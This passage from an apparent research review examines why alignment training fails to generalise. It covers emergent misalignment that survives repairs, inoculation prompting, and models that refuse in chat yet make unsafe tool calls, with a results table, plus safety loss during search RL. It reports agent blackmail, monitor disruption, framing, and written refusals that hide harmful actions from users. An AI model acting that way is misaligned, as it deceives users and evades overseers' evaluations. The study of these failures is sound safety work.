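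Training on good conversations after the insecure code did not fully solve the problem either. With up to 10,000 such examples, the models passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled a coding task. Passing the standard tests after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the misbehavior is gone. This finding doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' results, because they reported tests without such cues and used different data for their repair. Dubiński and colleagues note that Anthropic's researchers found misalignment limited to particular contexts after using RLHF to repair a model that had learned to cheat.

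A third remedy, inoculation prompting, changes the prompts in the bad training examples. If the prompt says that insecure code is acceptable in this case, the model can write it without learning that its character is malicious. Models trained this way behaved well on standard tests, but the inoculation prompt then triggered misconduct, as did harmless prompts with a similar form, even some with the opposite meaning. Golechha and colleagues also got unclear results with inoculation prompts. Among their Olmo 7B models, those trained with such prompts had the highest rates of monitor disruption and framing.

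Dubiński and colleagues used SFT in all their own experiments, but in some they took the bad examples from the model being trained, to bring the setup closer to RL. Less of the hidden misconduct remained after inoculation in these cases. Adding a chain of thought to examples from another source also helped, but neither change eliminated the hidden misconduct. Training a model on its own answers thus seems to limit how far its misconduct spreads, though the experiments don't show whether this holds for RL.

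The near-zero scores in Yudelson and Ivanov's study are also somewhat uncertain, because the models might misbehave only when a prompt contains a hidden trigger. Yudelson and Ivanov gave their models agentic tests and general questions, but do not report asking the general questions in the style of a coding task.

### Refusing in words and complying in actions

A change from conversation to action can have a similar effect without any harmful training data. Anthropic's Claude 4 models behaved well in the chats used for RLHF but sometimes resorted to blackmail as agents. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that good answers in chat are poor evidence of good behavior by an agent, and that alignment training based on chats has the same weakness. A chat question usually states the relevant facts in a few sentences and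 asks for a judgment, while an agent has to work out the same facts from many mostly irrelevant emails, files and messages. An agent can also take many more kinds of action and sees the results of each one, and the software around it changes how it plans.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured the difference directly. They wrote 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, each in a chat version and in versions that gave the model tools, such as one that changes a student's grade. A program counted a tool call as unsafe if it broke one of 20 fixed rules, for example by claiming to bypass a required approval. The main measure is the share of requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call when the model had tools. The last column below is calculated from the published rates and gives the same figure for requests that the model did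 not refuse in chat:

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, refused in chat | Unsafe call, not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Llama was about half as likely to make an unsafe tool call when it had refused the request in chat. A refusal made much less difference for Qwen. Command R looks safest mainly because it seldom used tools. It made a call for only 11 percent of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

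Some of the gap between the chat and tool versions of a request may come from their wording, since the tool version explicitly asks the model to use a particular tool and the chat version doesn't mention tools. Safety reminders in the instructions lowered the rate of unsafe tool calls after a chat refusal from 25 to 3 percent for Gemma, but only from 63 to 39 percent for Qwen. Gemma evidently had a tendency to refuse that the tool version didn't trigger without a reminder.

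Gupta and colleagues looked for that tendency in the models' internal activity. They found a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests and measured how strongly each prompt activated it. In four of the five models, activation was lower when tools were present, and in all five, low activation predicted unsafe calls. Restoring activation to the level of the chat version prevented between 13 and 90 percent of unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the models from using tools rather than by making their calls safer. Weaker activation of a learned refusal therefore only partly explains the unsafe calls.

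Some models refuse a harmful request in text but make the harmful tool call in the same reply. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), about a third of the harmful tool calls came with a written refusal. *Mind the GAP* (2026) had already reported this behavior. A user who sees only the text could believe the model had declined.

None of these three studies can show whether RL or SFT carries over better from chat to tool use, because they test finished models whose training combined several methods. *Before Retrieval Begins* does include a small experiment in which researchers fine-tuned several models on written refusals, with no tool calls in the data, and then tested them on other kinds of harmful request. In three combinations of model and training recipe, harmful tool calls became less common and the models still handled the harmless requests in the test. Other models broke down in training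 or stopped using tools even for harmless requests. Each result comes from a single run, but refusals learned in text evidently do sometimes carry over to tool calls.

### Safety lost while learning to search

Even if good conduct carries over to an agent, later RL on an unrelated skill may weaken it. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models to answer factual questions with a search tool. The reward depended on a correct final answer in the right format. In ordinary tests, the trained models refused harmful requests about as often as before, but under other conditions they were much more likely than the original models to search for harmful information. The effect appeared with both PPO and GRPO, and in models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

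The reward encouraged searches that closely matched the question, because these tended to find the answer. It never encouraged harm as such, since the training questions were harmless. But earlier safety training had taught the models to turn a harmful request into a safer search, which matches the request less closely, and nothing in the reward preserved this habit.

The usual KL penalty may not protect the model's behavior in new settings either, because the penalty applies only to the training prompts. As with forgetting, a model can stay close to the original on one task and still change on others.

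The damage is not inevitable. *ClawSafety* (2026) cites a study by Plaut in which agents kept their safety training when developers later trained them for helpfulness. Yang and colleagues also prevented most of the loss. They identified a pattern in the models' internal activity that accompanied harmful searches, and lowered the reward whenever a search moved toward it. This restored safety to its earlier level within 200 training steps, without reducing the models' accuracy or adding harmful requests to the training data.
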